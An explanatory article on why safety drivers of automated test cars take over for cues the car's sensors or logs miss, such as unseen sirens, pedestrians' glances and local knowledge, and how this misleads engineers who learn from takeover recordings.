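# Safety-driver takeovers triggered by cues outside the vehicle's sensors

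## Safety drivers, takeovers and what a car records

Companies that develop automated cars usually test them on public roads with a safety driver, who sits in the driver's seat, watches the car drive itself and takes control when needed. Engineers study the recordings of these takeovers and often train the next version of the driving software on them. Some of the recordings don't show what made the driver take over.

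Suppose a test car approaches a junction near a fire station. The safety driver hears a siren somewhere behind the buildings and brakes. The car's cameras and its lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light, show an empty crossing, and the software was about to drive across it. Braking was sensible whether or not a fire engine then comes out of the side street. But if the fire engine turns the other way and never comes into view, the recording shows a clear road, a car working normally and the driver braking. An engineer who reviews it later cannot tell whether the driver used good judgement or braked out of nervous habit.

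### Who sits in the driver's seat

California DMV's *Order to Adopt*, the text of the testing rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in 2026, describes a test driver as someone who sits in the driver's seat, monitors the driving environment, supervises both the vehicle and the automated driving system, and must be able to take over at any time. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the rules, adds that the driver has to watch what is going on around the vehicle, how the steering and brakes respond, and how the driving system reacts to its surroundings. Safety drivers watch the surroundings with their own eyes and ears, not through the car's sensors, so what they perceive can differ from what the sensors detect.

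The rules also require three years with a valid licence, a nearly clean driving record and a training course. The course must cover the particular system's capabilities and limits, defensive driving, and practice in recovering from hazardous situations.

Employers elsewhere look for similar people. For *Work with AI and Work for AI* (2023), Chu, Zong and colleagues interviewed 26 safety drivers from eight companies in China. Sixteen had driven freelance for gig platforms and eight had driven taxis. Their main duty was to assess the risk of the scene in real time, decide whether the car could handle it alone, and, if it couldn't, take control before the risk occurred. A precautionary takeover is one the driver makes before anything has gone wrong, because the driver expects that something might. A driver who does the job well will presumably produce many recordings that show no incident.

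A supervising owner is a private driver using a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed. The job differs from a safety driver's, though the two can look alike to someone on the pavement. Such a system is Level 2 on the Society of Automotive Engineers (SAE) scale, which runs from Level 0 (fully manual) to Level 5 (fully automated). At Level 2, the driver watches the road and remains responsible for safe driving. California's testing rules begin at Level 3, where the system performs the whole driving task under certain conditions, so their training and driving-record requirements don't apply to the owner of a Level 2 car.

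The owner is also travelling somewhere, and takes over for reasons unrelated to a fault. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers from 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They excluded clips in which the driver meant to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light or stop sign, and clips in which the road context was unclear. That left 6,206, or fewer than four in ten. Even setting aside the problem of missing causes, someone who treats every owner's takeover as a correction of the car will therefore be wrong very often.

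After a takeover, a company can ask its own safety driver why they braked, but owners seldom have anyone to tell. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026), a study of how drivers make sense of semi-automated cars, proposes giving them "meaningful channels for contributing to system improvement".

### Takeover and disengagement

In a takeover, a person presses a pedal, turns the wheel or pushes a button to take control from the automation. A disengagement is the switch from automated to manual control, whoever or whatever caused it. People use the words interchangeably, usually with little harm, but the two events don't always occur together.

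Wang and Zhou found that in 65.6% of takeovers involving braking or steering, the driver began to act while the assistance system was still engaged. The median lead was only 0.08 seconds, and it depends partly on how each system responds to a driver's input. Pressing the accelerator may override a system without switching it off, whereas cancelling with a button can end automated control without any pedal or steering input. In a takeover like the one at the fire station, the earlier gap between hearing the siren and acting is a bigger problem. A log of pedals and system states can record when the driver first touched the brake and when the system disengaged, but not when the driver heard the siren.

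Disengagements also differ in who starts them. In a driver-initiated disengagement, the safety driver decides to take over. In a system-initiated disengagement, the automation gives up control, for instance because it has detected a fault. According to the interviews by Chu and colleagues, the Level 3 cars handed control to the safety driver when a situation became too hard, while the Level 4 cars went into a safe state, such as pulling over, and waited for the driver to act.

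Zhang, Yang and Zhou (2021), in *Disengagement Cause-and-Effect Relationships Extraction Using an NLP Pipeline*, analysed the disengagement reports that companies filed in California from 2014 to 2020, and found that test drivers had initiated more than 80% of the disengagements. In their sample entries, Apple reported a system-initiated case from 2019 as "Motion planning timed out", which gives a cause inside the machine. Uber reported a test driver's disengagement from 2018 as "Precautionary Takeover or Operator Discretion", which doesn't identify what prompted the driver. Software can log the cause when it gives up control, but a driver's reason goes unrecorded unless someone asks for it, so hidden causes are mainly a problem of driver-initiated disengagements.

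The legal meaning of "disengagement" has been narrower than the everyday one. Under the California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode*, as it stood in September 2024, a deactivation of autonomous mode counted as a disengagement if it followed a detected failure, or if safe operation required the test driver to take immediate manual control. The California DMV later described the same rule as covering any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions". The two readings don't quite match, since a company that took the older wording strictly could have left out takeovers in which the driver braked just in case.

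### From sensors to a plan

An automated car's sensors pick up light, laser reflections, radio waves and sometimes sound. Software turns these signals into a description of the objects, lanes and motion around the car. The sensors and this software together form the perception stack. A planner then chooses a path and a speed, and a controller converts the plan into steering, braking and acceleration.

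The number and mix of sensors vary a great deal between cars. Waymo (2024), which operates robotaxis in the United States, announced a set of 13 cameras, 4 lidar units, 6 radar units and an array of outside microphones for its sixth-generation system. Each type carries a different sort of information, as Waymo (2026) describes:

- Cameras carry colour and fine detail, such as the state of a traffic light or the wording of a sign. They rely on light from the scene.
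- Lidar sends out its own laser beams and builds a three-dimensional picture from the reflections, a "point cloud", which gives accurate distances by day and night.
- Radar gives the distance, speed and size of objects, and keeps working in rain, snow and darkness.
- Outside microphones pick up sirens and railway crossings, and help to work out where the sound is coming from.

Cameras and lidar need a mostly clear line of sight to an object, and radar does little better when a building is in the way, but sound can travel around corners. Waymo claims that its microphones often detect a siren, and the direction in which it is travelling, before the other sensors have the vehicle in view. The company gives no figures, but the claim is consistent with how sound travels. The fire-station scene closely matches this description, except that only the human was listening.

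The perception stack then has to discard most of the raw signal. A camera image has millions of pixels, but the planner needs something more like a list of objects, such as a stationary pedestrian or a moving van, with their positions and speeds. If the list leaves out some property of the scene, the planner can't use it, even if it is plainly visible in the image. Some newer systems use a single neural network to go from sensor input to driving path and may have no explicit list. They still reduce the signal, and a detail the network has not learned to use will not change what the car does.

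The car or its operator stores a takeover log, which contains the sensor data, system outputs and driver inputs from the seconds around a takeover. The contents vary, but no log includes everything.

### Hidden cues

A hidden cue is information that the driver acted on but that is missing from a learning system's training data. It can go missing at three points between the street and the training set.

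The car may never have sensed the cue that prompted the driver to take over. A siren near a fire station is one example, if the car has no outside microphones. Better software can't recover such a cue from the log, because the car never recorded it, so the company has to fit another sensor or ask the driver. Drivers may also take over because of something they remember about a street, which no sensor on the car can detect.

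The sensors can also record a cue that the car's representation of the scene leaves out. Suppose a pedestrian at the kerb glances at the approaching car and then looks away, and the safety driver concludes that the pedestrian is about to step out. The camera records the glance, but the object list contains only a pedestrian, a position and a speed of zero. A person can later find the cue in the video, provided that the company kept the footage and the face is clear enough to make out.

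A car's log can also miss something as large as another vehicle. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 safety-critical takeovers and found 97 in which the vehicle ahead was clearly visible on the video but missing from the logged signals, late to appear in them or inconsistent with them. They could not identify which component was at fault because they had no access to the internal target selection of factory-fitted systems. Some of those cars may have tracked the vehicle ahead correctly without the log showing it, but that makes no difference to a system that learns only from the logged signals.

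Finally, the car may sense a cue and represent it correctly, but the log may not keep it. For example, a car in the next lane may drift over its line and correct itself. When it draws alongside half a minute later, the safety driver takes over to give it room. The perception stack tracks the other car throughout, but a clip that starts ten seconds before the disengagement, as Wang and Zhou's clips do, shows it only driving steadily. A longer clip would include the drift.

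Whether a cue is hidden therefore depends on what the training data contains. The same siren is hidden in a car without outside microphones but need not be hidden in a Waymo robotaxi, which has them. Even with a microphone, the siren stays hidden from the learning system if neither the sound nor a record of the siren makes it into the training set.

A takeover can be precautionary, triggered by a hidden cue, or both. A safety driver may take over early because of a wobbling cyclist whom every sensor is tracking, so the takeover is precautionary but its cause is in the log. Another driver may brake on hearing a shout from the pavement when the car has already begun to do something dangerous. That cue is hidden, but the takeover comes too late to be precautionary.

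It is hard to establish how common hidden cues are. The California DMV's new reports include cause categories for software and hardware issues, weather and the actions of other road users, but none for a cause that the car failed to record. In Wang and Zhou's study, the reviewers left out events with unclear road context. That was reasonable for their purpose, but they may well have dropped takeovers triggered by hidden cues, which any method that relies on identifying the cause will tend to undercount.

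### Why developers learn from takeovers

Most driving is uneventful, and a driving system learns little new from it, but a takeover marks a moment when an attentive person judged that the car should not continue driving itself. The recording also captures what the person did next, so the developer gets both a difficult situation and a suggested way to handle it.

The most direct way to use such recordings is imitation learning, in which a developer gives a system many recorded situations, each paired with the action a human took, and adjusts the system until its output is close to the human's. The basic procedure doesn't identify why the human acted. If the recorded situation contains the reason, the system may learn to link the action to it. If not, the system will link the action to whatever the recording does contain, which at the fire station is an empty crossing.

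The siren is also a confounder, a factor that influences both the driver's action and the outcome and so distorts the apparent link between them. It makes the driver brake, and it also means that a fire engine may be about to cross. An analyst who compares many passes through that junction without knowing about the sirens will find that fire engines turn up more often when drivers brake. Braking then looks like a sign of trouble, or even a cause of it, when it actually kept the car out of the way.

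Developers can also try to check whether a takeover was needed by running a counterfactual replay, which uses the log to simulate what the car would have done had the driver not taken over. The replay includes only what the car logged and what the replay's builders assume. If the fire engine never came into view of the car's sensors, the simulated car crosses an empty junction without a collision, and the safety driver appears to have braked for no reason.

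A car may still be able to learn from such drivers. Drivers nearby may pull over when they hear the siren, and a camera can record that even if the car has no microphone. Researchers use the term imitability for whether a learner that sees less than the expert can still match the expert's performance from the recorded data. That depends on which cue the sensors missed and what traces it left in the log.

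## Sounds, eye contact and gestures

Safety drivers can hear vehicles they cannot yet see and guess what a pedestrian intends from a turn of the head or a wave. These cues are physically present, so a car with suitable sensors could record them too. Sound is the simpler case because a recording either contains a siren or doesn't, whereas roadside observers often can't tell whether two people have made eye contact.

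### Sirens, horns and tyres

A driver learns from a siren that an emergency vehicle is nearby and, with less certainty, which way it is coming from. The direction affects what the driver should do. Waymo (2017) explained that its minivans might pull over for a siren coming from behind but yield at a junction for one coming from ahead. A safety driver who takes over has to make the same choice. Two takeovers at the same junction may therefore look alike on camera until the driver brakes in one and steers to the kerb in the other, and a log without sound does not show why they differ.

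A horn is hard to interpret because the driver has to work out who is honking, at whom and why. Some horns warn of danger, while others come from an impatient driver behind, and a safety driver may take over partly out of embarrassment. Screeching tyres are less ambiguous, since they mean that someone nearby is braking or cornering hard, but they leave little time to look for the car. *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022) gives both as examples of sounds that a human driver hears but a learner without a microphone misses.

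It is less clear how many seconds of warning a siren gives a driver before the emergency vehicle comes into view. Waymo wrote in 2017 that drivers often hear an emergency vehicle before they see it, but gave no figure. The warning time presumably varies a great deal with nearby buildings, traffic noise and whether the windows are open.

### Hearing a car before it appears

*Hearing What You Cannot See* (Schulz, Mattar and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a car could use tyre and engine noise to detect another car behind a blind corner.

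The researchers fixed 56 small microphones to the roof rack of a Toyota Prius and made recordings at five T-junctions in the inner city of Delft, where walls hid the crossing road. The Prius stood still 7 to 10 metres back from the junction in some recordings and drove towards it at about 15 km/h in others. The system had to classify each one-second sample of sound as one of four cases: a hidden car approaching from the left, a hidden car approaching from the right, a car already in view, or no car.

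A sound reaches each microphone at a slightly different moment, and software can use the differences to estimate how much sound is arriving from each direction. At a blind corner, the strongest sound from a hidden car tends to bounce off the opposite wall, so software that picks the loudest direction can place a car on the left when it is approaching from the right. Schulz and colleagues instead gave the whole pattern of sound, across 30 directions, to a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ones into categories.

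With the Prius parked, the classifier was correct 92% of the time. Always giving the most common answer would have scored about 34%. The loudest-direction method scored 64% on an easier version of the task that left out the "no car" answer.

To measure timing, the researchers divided the recordings made with the Prius parked into 328 for training the classifier and 83 for testing it. Just before the other car came into view, the classifier was right 94% of the time, and it reached that accuracy more than one second earlier than a camera-based detector. A car travelling at 30 km/h covers a little over eight metres in a second. The lead over human sight is somewhat shorter, because the camera detector generally reacted once the other car's bonnet was visible, while an alert driver might notice the first few centimetres of bumper.

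The system's accuracy fell to 76% while the Prius was driving, and it missed many of the cars approaching from the left. The moving system scored 84% in the more enclosed streets and 75% in the more open ones. The researchers suspect that the walls in the enclosed streets reflected more of the sound and kept out other noise. When they trained the system on one type of street and tested it on the other, its accuracy was only 53% to 56%. They used the same Škoda for most of the approaches and recorded only when no other motor traffic was on the roads at the junction, so a busy street would probably be harder.

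The study tested a machine and did not test how well people can do the same thing from inside a closed car. But the sound does contain the information, so a safety driver who brakes on hearing an engine behind a wall may well be responding to something real. Such a takeover is easier to explain afterwards than one for a fire engine that turned the other way, because the hidden car will usually drive into view a moment later and an engineer can see it in the clip. A system that learns to predict the driver's action has only the sensor data from before the takeover, when the junction is still empty.

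Cost doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to fitting the equipment. The microphones cost about a dollar each, and with the car parked, the best arrangement of seven did about as well as all 56. Electric cars may also be loud enough to detect. Schulz and colleagues cite measurements showing that at 20 to 30 km/h, tyre noise makes them about as loud as combustion-engine cars.

### Which cars can hear a siren

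Waymo has fitted outside microphones since at least 2017, when it claimed that its minivans could detect sounds from twice as far away as with its previous sensors. It says its current cars have several microphones around the sensor dome on the roof, placed to reduce wind noise. The only sounds it says they detect are those of sirens and railway crossings, so it is unclear whether the cars respond to horns, skidding tyres or traffic around a corner. *Building Ears for Robots* (2023), a paper on the design of machine hearing, calls outside microphones essential for reliable siren detection and describes the arrays on robotaxis as among the first mass-produced systems of their kind.

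It is harder to tell what sounds other companies' cars can detect. Zoox (2025) states in a guide to its test vehicles that they yield or pull over for an emergency vehicle with its lights and siren on. This doesn't show whether the cars have microphones, because a camera could detect the lights.

Most of the people who supervise Tesla's cars are owners rather than employees. Tesla's *Disclaimers*, a page of the Model S manual, lists detection of approaching emergency vehicles among the features that use a microphone. The manual doesn't give the microphone's position, but *Tesla to Display Emergency Vehicle Alert When Vehicle Hears Siren*, an article on the enthusiast site Not Tesla App, reports that it is inside the cabin and that most Teslas have only one. A cabin microphone picks up roughly what the driver can hear, including music. A single microphone provides no arrival times to compare,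 so it can't locate a siren the way the array in Delft located cars.

A car can also detect a siren without changing how it drives. Not Tesla App's *Tesla to Start Using Audio and Vision in FSD V13.4* reported a plan to feed sound into Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-assistance system. The notes for a later version, which Electrek's *Tesla FSD v14 release notes* (2025) reproduced that October, announce that the car will now pull over or yield for emergency vehicles, but that entry doesn't mention sound. The car may be using only its cameras, or both cameras and sound.

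Siren recordings stay on the vehicle by default, and Tesla receives them only if the owner has agreed to share them. Shared recordings last up to 60 seconds, and Tesla does not link them to the owner's account or the vehicle's identification number. Not a Tesla App reports that the car originally saved a clip when it detected a siren, and that a later update changed the trigger to detecting an emergency vehicle. In both versions the car's own detection starts the recording, so if an owner brakes for a faint siren that the car has not detected, there will be no clip. Tesla will therefore tend to lack sound from the cases where the human did better than the car.

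### The case for eye contact

Many people believe that drivers and pedestrians settle who goes first by looking at each other. *Joint Attention in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction* (2018) describes eye contact as perhaps the foundation of social interaction, and says pedestrians commonly use it to show drivers they intend to cross. Road authorities such as California's Department of Motor Vehicles have told pedestrians to make eye contact with approaching drivers to be sure the drivers have seen them.

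A safety driver may be able to use eye contact with pedestrians to work out who goes first, which the car does not do. A pedestrian who looks at the car has probably noticed it and may wait, while one who is staring at a phone may step out without checking. The driver has to judge the glance together with other cues, since people can also look quickly at the car just before deciding to run across.

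A glance may also come earlier than other signs. Lee and Domeyer, in *Editorial to the Special Issue on Road User Interactions*, review 15 recent studies, including one by Theisen and colleagues in which people walked on a treadmill in virtual reality. At the start of an encounter, head movements were the main sign that someone intended to cross, and walking speed became informative later. The editorial doesn't give the difference in seconds. A car that records only position and speed would have to wait until walking speed became informative.

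### What happens at real crossings

Roadside observers have found few deliberate signals. In *Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic*, Lee, Madigan and colleagues (2020) watched pedestrians cross at six sites in Leeds, Athens and Munich and recorded 701 interactions in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approached the same space at about the same time. Nobody sounded a horn, and only two drivers flashed their headlights. About 4% of drivers and 6% of pedestrians made a hand gesture.

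However, 89% of the pedestrians looked towards the approaching vehicle. The team had also planned to record eye contact, but dropped it after a pilot because the observers couldn't establish it with certainty. The study is therefore good evidence that horns and gestures are rare at such places, but only weak evidence about eye contact. All six sites had a speed limit of around 50 km/h, and Lee and colleagues warn that people may signal more where traffic is slower, or when two road users meet at close range and neither moves.

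The team also questioned 144 pedestrians who had just crossed. Only 27% reported using eye contact to signal that they wanted to cross, and about half of those in Leeds and Athens said they had used no information from the driver. They relied more on the vehicle's speed, its distance and whether it was braking. Three people in Leeds mentioned, without prompting, that they listened to the traffic.

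A more basic objection is that pedestrians often can't see the driver's eyes. In *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (2019), AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues showed people photographs of a car taken from a pedestrian's eye height, at distances from 5 to 30 metres and in nine kinds of light. In one online experiment, 180 people judged where the driver was looking. At 15 metres, 91% of the responses were "I can't see", and even at 5 metres, 60% were. When people gave an answer, they were right about 60% of the time, not much better than guessing between the two options.

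Before the experiments, 66% of participants said they usually try to make eye contact when crossing, and 79% believed pedestrians could see through a windscreen well enough to do so. Afterwards, 53% still believed this.

Judging from photographs on a screen is harder than judging on the road, where a pedestrian can move their head and watch the car come closer. In *Understanding cyclists' perception of driverless vehicles through eye-tracking and interviews* (Berge, de Winter and colleagues, 2024), 37 cyclists rode past a real, slow-moving car whose driver was sometimes disguised as an empty seat. On the first few passes, with no instructions, 30% mentioned the missing driver. When asked to look for a driver, the cyclists correctly judged whether one was there 93% of the time. So people can see into a car better than the photographs suggest, at least at low speed and when they are trying.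 But noticing that someone is in the seat is much easier than seeing which way they are looking.

### Seeing the pedestrian from the driver's seat

AlAdawy and colleagues tested what pedestrians can see of drivers. For a takeover, the driver's view of the pedestrian matters instead, and it is often much better. The pedestrian is standing in the open, and the driver can notice that a head has turned towards the car without seeing the person's pupils.

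AlAdawy and colleagues distinguish looking to communicate from looking to see. A pedestrian who turns towards a windscreen full of reflections may be unable to see the driver, and so be wrong to believe they have made eye contact, but still show the driver that they know the car is there. The finding that pedestrians can't see drivers' eyes is therefore weak evidence that safety drivers don't use pedestrians' glances.

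Some evidence suggests that such glances affect drivers' behavior. AlAdawy and colleagues cite a field experiment by Guéguen and colleagues in which significantly more drivers stopped at a crosswalk when the pedestrian looked them in the eyes than when the pedestrian looked above their heads. Because the researchers chose where the pedestrian looked, the difference is hard to attribute to bolder people both staring more and stepping out sooner. However, the participants were ordinary drivers, not people supervising an automated car.

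More recent work points to a similar, limited role. Among the studies that Lee and Domeyer review, Mohammadi and colleagues modelled encounters between drivers and cyclists at a junction in Sweden. The drivers relied on how the cyclist was moving, but the cyclist's glances and pedalling also affected whether drivers gave way. Pipkorn and colleagues found that American drivers and pedestrians exchanged cues in 60% of encounters, usually near the beginning. This figure is not directly comparable with the 4% to 6% who gestured in Leeds, Athens and Munich, because Pipkorn and colleagues counted movement and gaze as well as waving.

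The layout of the road seems to explain much of the remaining variation. In *Quantifying the Role of Kinematic and Behavioral Features in Driver-Pedestrian Interaction*, Noonan, Gershon and colleagues (2025) inferred from real encounters which factors people were weighing. At designated crossings, such as zebra crossings, the pedestrian's pauses, changes in acceleration and the time gaps between driver and pedestrian mattered. Where there was no marked crossing, distance and mutual gaze were important. This makes sense because the rules at a zebra crossing already settle who should give way.

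*Analysis of Driver and Pedestrian Gesture Use in the Boston Area* (Şahin İppoliti, Weibert and colleagues, 2025) examined video of drivers who had yielded to pedestrians and found that gestures were more common where the right of way was unclear. Drivers gestured to sort out who should go first, while pedestrians gestured to say thank you. People usually thank a driver after the driver has given way, so a wave of thanks would usually come too late to have caused the driver to brake.

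An overall rate of gestures can therefore mislead in either direction. Gestures may be rare across a whole city but still matter in car parks, on narrow streets and at unmarked crossings. If a test fleet spends much of its time in such places, its safety drivers will probably rely on gestures more often than the figures from 50 km/h roads suggest.

### Can the car read a glance or a wave?

Cameras on an automated car often record a pedestrian's head and hands. To use these images, the software has to find the person, estimate the position of the head or arms, and decide what the posture means. The last step is difficult even with a perfect image because a raised palm, for example, can mean "stop", "thank you" or "go ahead", depending on who has just done what.

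*Understanding Pedestrian Gesture Misrecognition* (2025) examined why machines misread pedestrians' gestures, which it describes as subtle, ambiguous and dependent on context. The researchers gave scenes from a public dataset of encounters between pedestrians and vehicles to GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that interprets images and text, and also reviewed the videos manually. They used the model to diagnose the causes of errors rather than to measure performance, and it was already old when they published, so the study is a poor guide to how well current systems perform. Better models may well make fewer errors, but software will probably still misread gestures that confuse people at the roadside.

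Recognising a gesture helps only if the result also reaches the planner and changes the car's path or speed. Waymo's post describing its current sensors doesn't mention gaze or hand signals, but it is promotional and may not list everything the software does. A developer could test whether a glance affects the planner by running the same simulated scene twice and changing only the direction of the pedestrian's head. If the planned path and speed stay exactly the same, the glance has no effect on the planner's output in that scene, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

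Developers may have decided that detecting social signals isn't worth the effort. Berge and colleagues describe a dispute among researchers. Some see the loss of these signals as an obstacle for automated cars, while others think that people overestimate their importance and that road users rely mostly on speed and distance. If the second group is right, it is doubtful that a car needs to detect the signals at all. The evidence fits that view fairly well at marked crossings but less well at unmarked ones.

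### What the driver reports and what made the driver act

After a takeover, a safety driver may explain that "he looked straight at me and I knew he was going to go". This may be true, but it is also the sort of explanation that people produce after the event. AlAdawy and colleagues suggest that this is why so many pedestrians believe they made eye contact with a driver when they could not have. The pedestrian looks at the windscreen, the car slows down, and the pedestrian concludes that the look caused it to slow. They add that the wording of a question can also change how people report an experience.

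Safety drivers could misidentify the cue that made them take over. Suppose a pedestrian glances at the car and shifts their weight forward at the same moment. The driver remembers the glance but may have braked because of the small movement, which the perception stack may have tracked. An engineer who takes the driver's account at face value will look for a way to detect gaze, even though the car may already have had the information it needed.

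Studies that collect drivers' own accounts have the same weakness. Lee and Domeyer describe a study in which Felbel and colleagues asked motorway drivers to talk through lane changes. Of the communication the drivers described, 42% was movement, 45% was context such as the spacing between vehicles, and 13% was explicit signals such as indicators. Those figures cover only what drivers notice and can put into words. Finding out what changes their behaviour requires varying one cue while holding the others constant, as Guéguen and colleagues did with the pedestrian's gaze.

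Schulz, AlAdawy, Lee and their colleagues showed that the cues exist, or that people use them in ordinary traffic. None of their work involved a safety driver taking over from an automated car, so it does not show how often the cues prompt takeovers.

Confirming the cause of a single takeover would require evidence beyond the driver's memory. A recording from a cheap microphone in the cabin could show that a siren was audible before the driver moved. This would support the driver's account but not prove it, because the driver might have been braking for something else. A glance is harder to confirm. The camera must have captured the pedestrian's face at a usable resolution, from an angle close to the driver's. Someone must then judge whether the pedestrian was looking at the driver, the car or something behind it, which the observers in Leeds, Athens and Munich gave up trying to do.

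## Local knowledge, anticipated hazards and social pressure

A safety driver may take over outside a school at five to three because they know the children come out at three, even if they see the same empty pavement as the car's cameras. The cue is in the driver's memory, so a better camera would not detect it. Drivers also take over because of cues inside the cabin, such as a passenger's gasp or their own embarrassment at the car's behaviour. Researchers mostly have to ask drivers about these causes, and drivers can be wrong about why they acted.

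### Interviews with 103 Tesla drivers

Nordhoff and De Winter (2023), in *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, analysed interviews with 103 users of two Tesla driver-assistance systems, Autopilot and FSD Beta (an early version of Full Self-Driving that also worked away from highways). About four in five used both. The researchers recruited participants through Tesla forums and social media and interviewed them over Zoom. The analysis covers their answers about whether and why they disengage each system, and when each system disengages by itself. Nordhoff sorted the answers using an existing list of disengagement causes, adding categories where the list lacked one. Every category in the results came up at least five times.

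The paper gives no counts beyond that threshold, so it shows which reasons drivers give but not how common each one is. The study also defined "disengaging" to include leaving the system off for a whole trip, or for weeks, as well as taking control from it on the road. This matters for several of the reasons below, because a system that the driver never switches on can't produce a takeover log.

Nordhoff and De Winter summarise the reasons for takeovers in a "triadic model" of the driver, the automation and other people. The driver watches the automation and takes over if they think they can handle the situation better. Whether the driver is tired, frustrated or in a hurry also matters. The automation monitors the driver too, for instance through sensors in the steering wheel, and may switch itself off if the driver seems inattentive or goes too fast. The driver also guesses how a passenger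 or a motorist behind feels about the car's behaviour, and may take over for their sake. The car can't record the driver's guess that a motorist behind is getting annoyed, although it can record how closely that motorist is following.

The interviewees were volunteers from online forums, 91% of them men and 30% engineers, so they were not typical motorists. They described their own cars from memory. The order of the questions may also have encouraged explanations about safety, because the interview plan placed questions about when drivers felt unsafe, and whether this changed how they used the system, before the question about why they disengaged it.

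The software was also an early version. One driver discussed version 10.2, and Tesla had reached version 14 by October 2025, so the complaints about running stop signs or steering into bike lanes are a poor guide to current cars. Takeovers prompted by a passenger's dislike of the system or a driver's hurry probably depend less on the version.

More recent interviews don't show how much has changed. *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) covers 16 owners, but ten had FSD Beta and only two had FSD without the "Beta" label. They described many of the same trouble spots, including roundabouts and left turns across oncoming traffic. If newer software makes fewer obvious mistakes while drivers remain just as cautious, hurried or embarrassed, those reasons will account for a growing share of takeovers, but neither set of interviews can test this.

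### What drivers remember about a street

A map can include a school's location and closing time, and a developer can make the car slow down there at three o'clock on school days. The map will still be wrong on a day when the school closes early, but a driver with a child there would know about the early closing.

A driveway that delivery vans often block is harder to put on a map because the vans keep no fixed hours. If someone decided that blockages were worth counting, a fleet whose cars pass every day could estimate how often the driveway is blocked. This would give the car a probability much like the driver's own estimate. A single test car that passes once a month would not collect enough observations.

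A driver may also take over at a junction because they remember that the current software version failed there last week. The company may already have a record of that failure, since it probably ended in a logged takeover. But the clip of today's takeover lasts only a few seconds and doesn't refer to the earlier one. The company could recover the cue without a new sensor by linking takeovers that happened at the same place with the same software version. The link would need an expiry date, because an update may fix the problem while the driver keeps taking over there.

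The Tesla owners described using their memory of particular roads to decide when to switch Autopilot off. One switched it off before a freeway corner where the map data was wrong, then switched it on again afterwards. Another tried every update on the same stretches of road and, if the car did something bad a few times on one of them, stopped using the system there until the next update.

A log from the freeway corner would show an ordinary bend and a driver calmly switching the system off. An engineer would struggle to explain the takeover from one such log, but from thirty at the same spot could infer that something about the place bothers the driver, even without knowing what it is. Repeated takeovers can therefore reveal local knowledge, provided that the company keeps the locations and compares them.

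Some local knowledge concerns other drivers' habits. One Californian in *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* set her Tesla to follow the car ahead as closely as it would allow, because otherwise people kept cutting in front of her. She also turned off the lane-departure warning, since drivers in her area routinely cut corners and the lanes seemed to allow for it. A fleet could measure how often people cut in at different following distances, even though no single clip shows such a habit, so a learning system might pick it up from the combined data without anyone explaining it.

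Most of the 16 owners had never tried to give structured feedback about such things. The one who regularly did lived on a gravel road where Autopilot jerked, and he kept pressing a button that saves a short recording for Tesla's engineers. An update eventually improved the car's behaviour there, but he couldn't tell whether his recordings had contributed.

Drivers also take over because they know too little about a place. Several of Nordhoff and De Winter's interviewees left the automation off on unfamiliar roads, or watched it more closely. One said the system might be able to handle New York City, but they hadn't tested it there enough to be comfortable.

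At a given junction, one driver may take over because they have seen the car fail there six times, and another because they have never been there before. Clips of the two takeovers can look identical, but only the experienced driver's takeover is evidence of a problem at the junction. A company could often tell them apart by checking how many times each driver had been through the junction. It has this information for its own safety drivers, and the information does not depend on their memory or honesty.

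### Reading the signs of a hazard

Experienced drivers react to signs that a hazard may soon develop, such as a ball rolling into the road, which a child may chase, or people getting off a bus, who may walk out in front of it. Psychologists call this skill hazard perception, and often test it by showing people film of a road and timing how soon they respond to a developing hazard.

A camera can see the ball and the bus as well as the driver can, but the driver also infers that an unseen child may follow the ball. If the perception stack lists the ball only as a small moving object, its output does not include that possibility. A system might learn the connection from enough examples, but examples in which a ball precedes a child are rare, and a careful driver will have slowed down in most of them.

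Researchers can measure how far ahead drivers act in ordinary traffic. Yang, McKerral and colleagues (2023), in *Takeover Context Matters*, studied 739 takeovers by 16 men during everyday trips. Eight drove Cadillacs with Super Cruise, a system restricted to highways, and eight drove Teslas with Autopilot. The researchers grouped the takeovers by how the car moved in the ten seconds after the automation went off. They then examined the ten seconds before each takeover and up to a minute after it.

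In 467 of the 739 takeovers, the driver took over at highway speed and then changed speed and direction very little. In another 171, the driver took over at about highway speed but then clearly braked. These braking takeovers are relevant to anticipation because the ten seconds before them looked much like the ten seconds before the uneventful 467. The vehicle ahead was generally no closer, and the car had hardly changed speed.

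Drivers usually took over before the likely reason appeared. In the Teslas, half of the braking takeovers came within a minute before an exit or a smaller road, with an average gap of 15 seconds. The Cadillac figures were similar, at 42% and 14.5 seconds, though the percentage rests on only 26 takeovers with location data. Where there was no exit, the cars still slowed to about 20 mph on average at some point between ten seconds and a minute after the takeover, compared with about 43 mph after the uneventful takeovers. Yang and colleagues conclude that drivers were preparing for slow traffic or other conditions they could foresee, such as police cars with flashing lights at the roadside.

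An exit is part of the driver's route, not a hazard, so the study is better evidence that drivers act early than that they are good at spotting danger. Part of the later slowing may also have been the driver's own choice. The study still matters for takeover logs, because a clip that stops ten seconds after the takeover would end before the average exit, and an engineer would see a driver braking on an open road. Recording for another minute would often show why the driver braked.

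### When a precaution succeeds

A longer clip helps only if what the driver expected happens. Suppose a test car is approaching a parked van at 50 km/h, and the safety driver takes over and slows to 20 km/h because they think a child might step out from behind it. With a reaction time of one second and firm braking, a car needs about 30 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 8 metres from 20 km/h. If a child steps out 15 metres ahead, the slower car stops in time, whereas the faster one would hit the child at close to 50 km/h.

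When a safety driver takes over and slows near a van in case a child appears, and one does, the log shows an unhurried stop. On most days no child appears, and the log shows the car driving slowly past the van. Neither recording contains an emergency, so a filter that looks for hard braking or a near miss would discard both.

Suppose also that a child steps out on one in fifty such occasions. The driver can't tell which one it will be, so it makes sense to slow down every time. An engineer who reviews twenty of these takeovers has about a two-in-three chance of finding no child in any of them (0.98^20 ≈ 0.67). If that happens, the engineer could reasonably conclude that the driver is too nervous.

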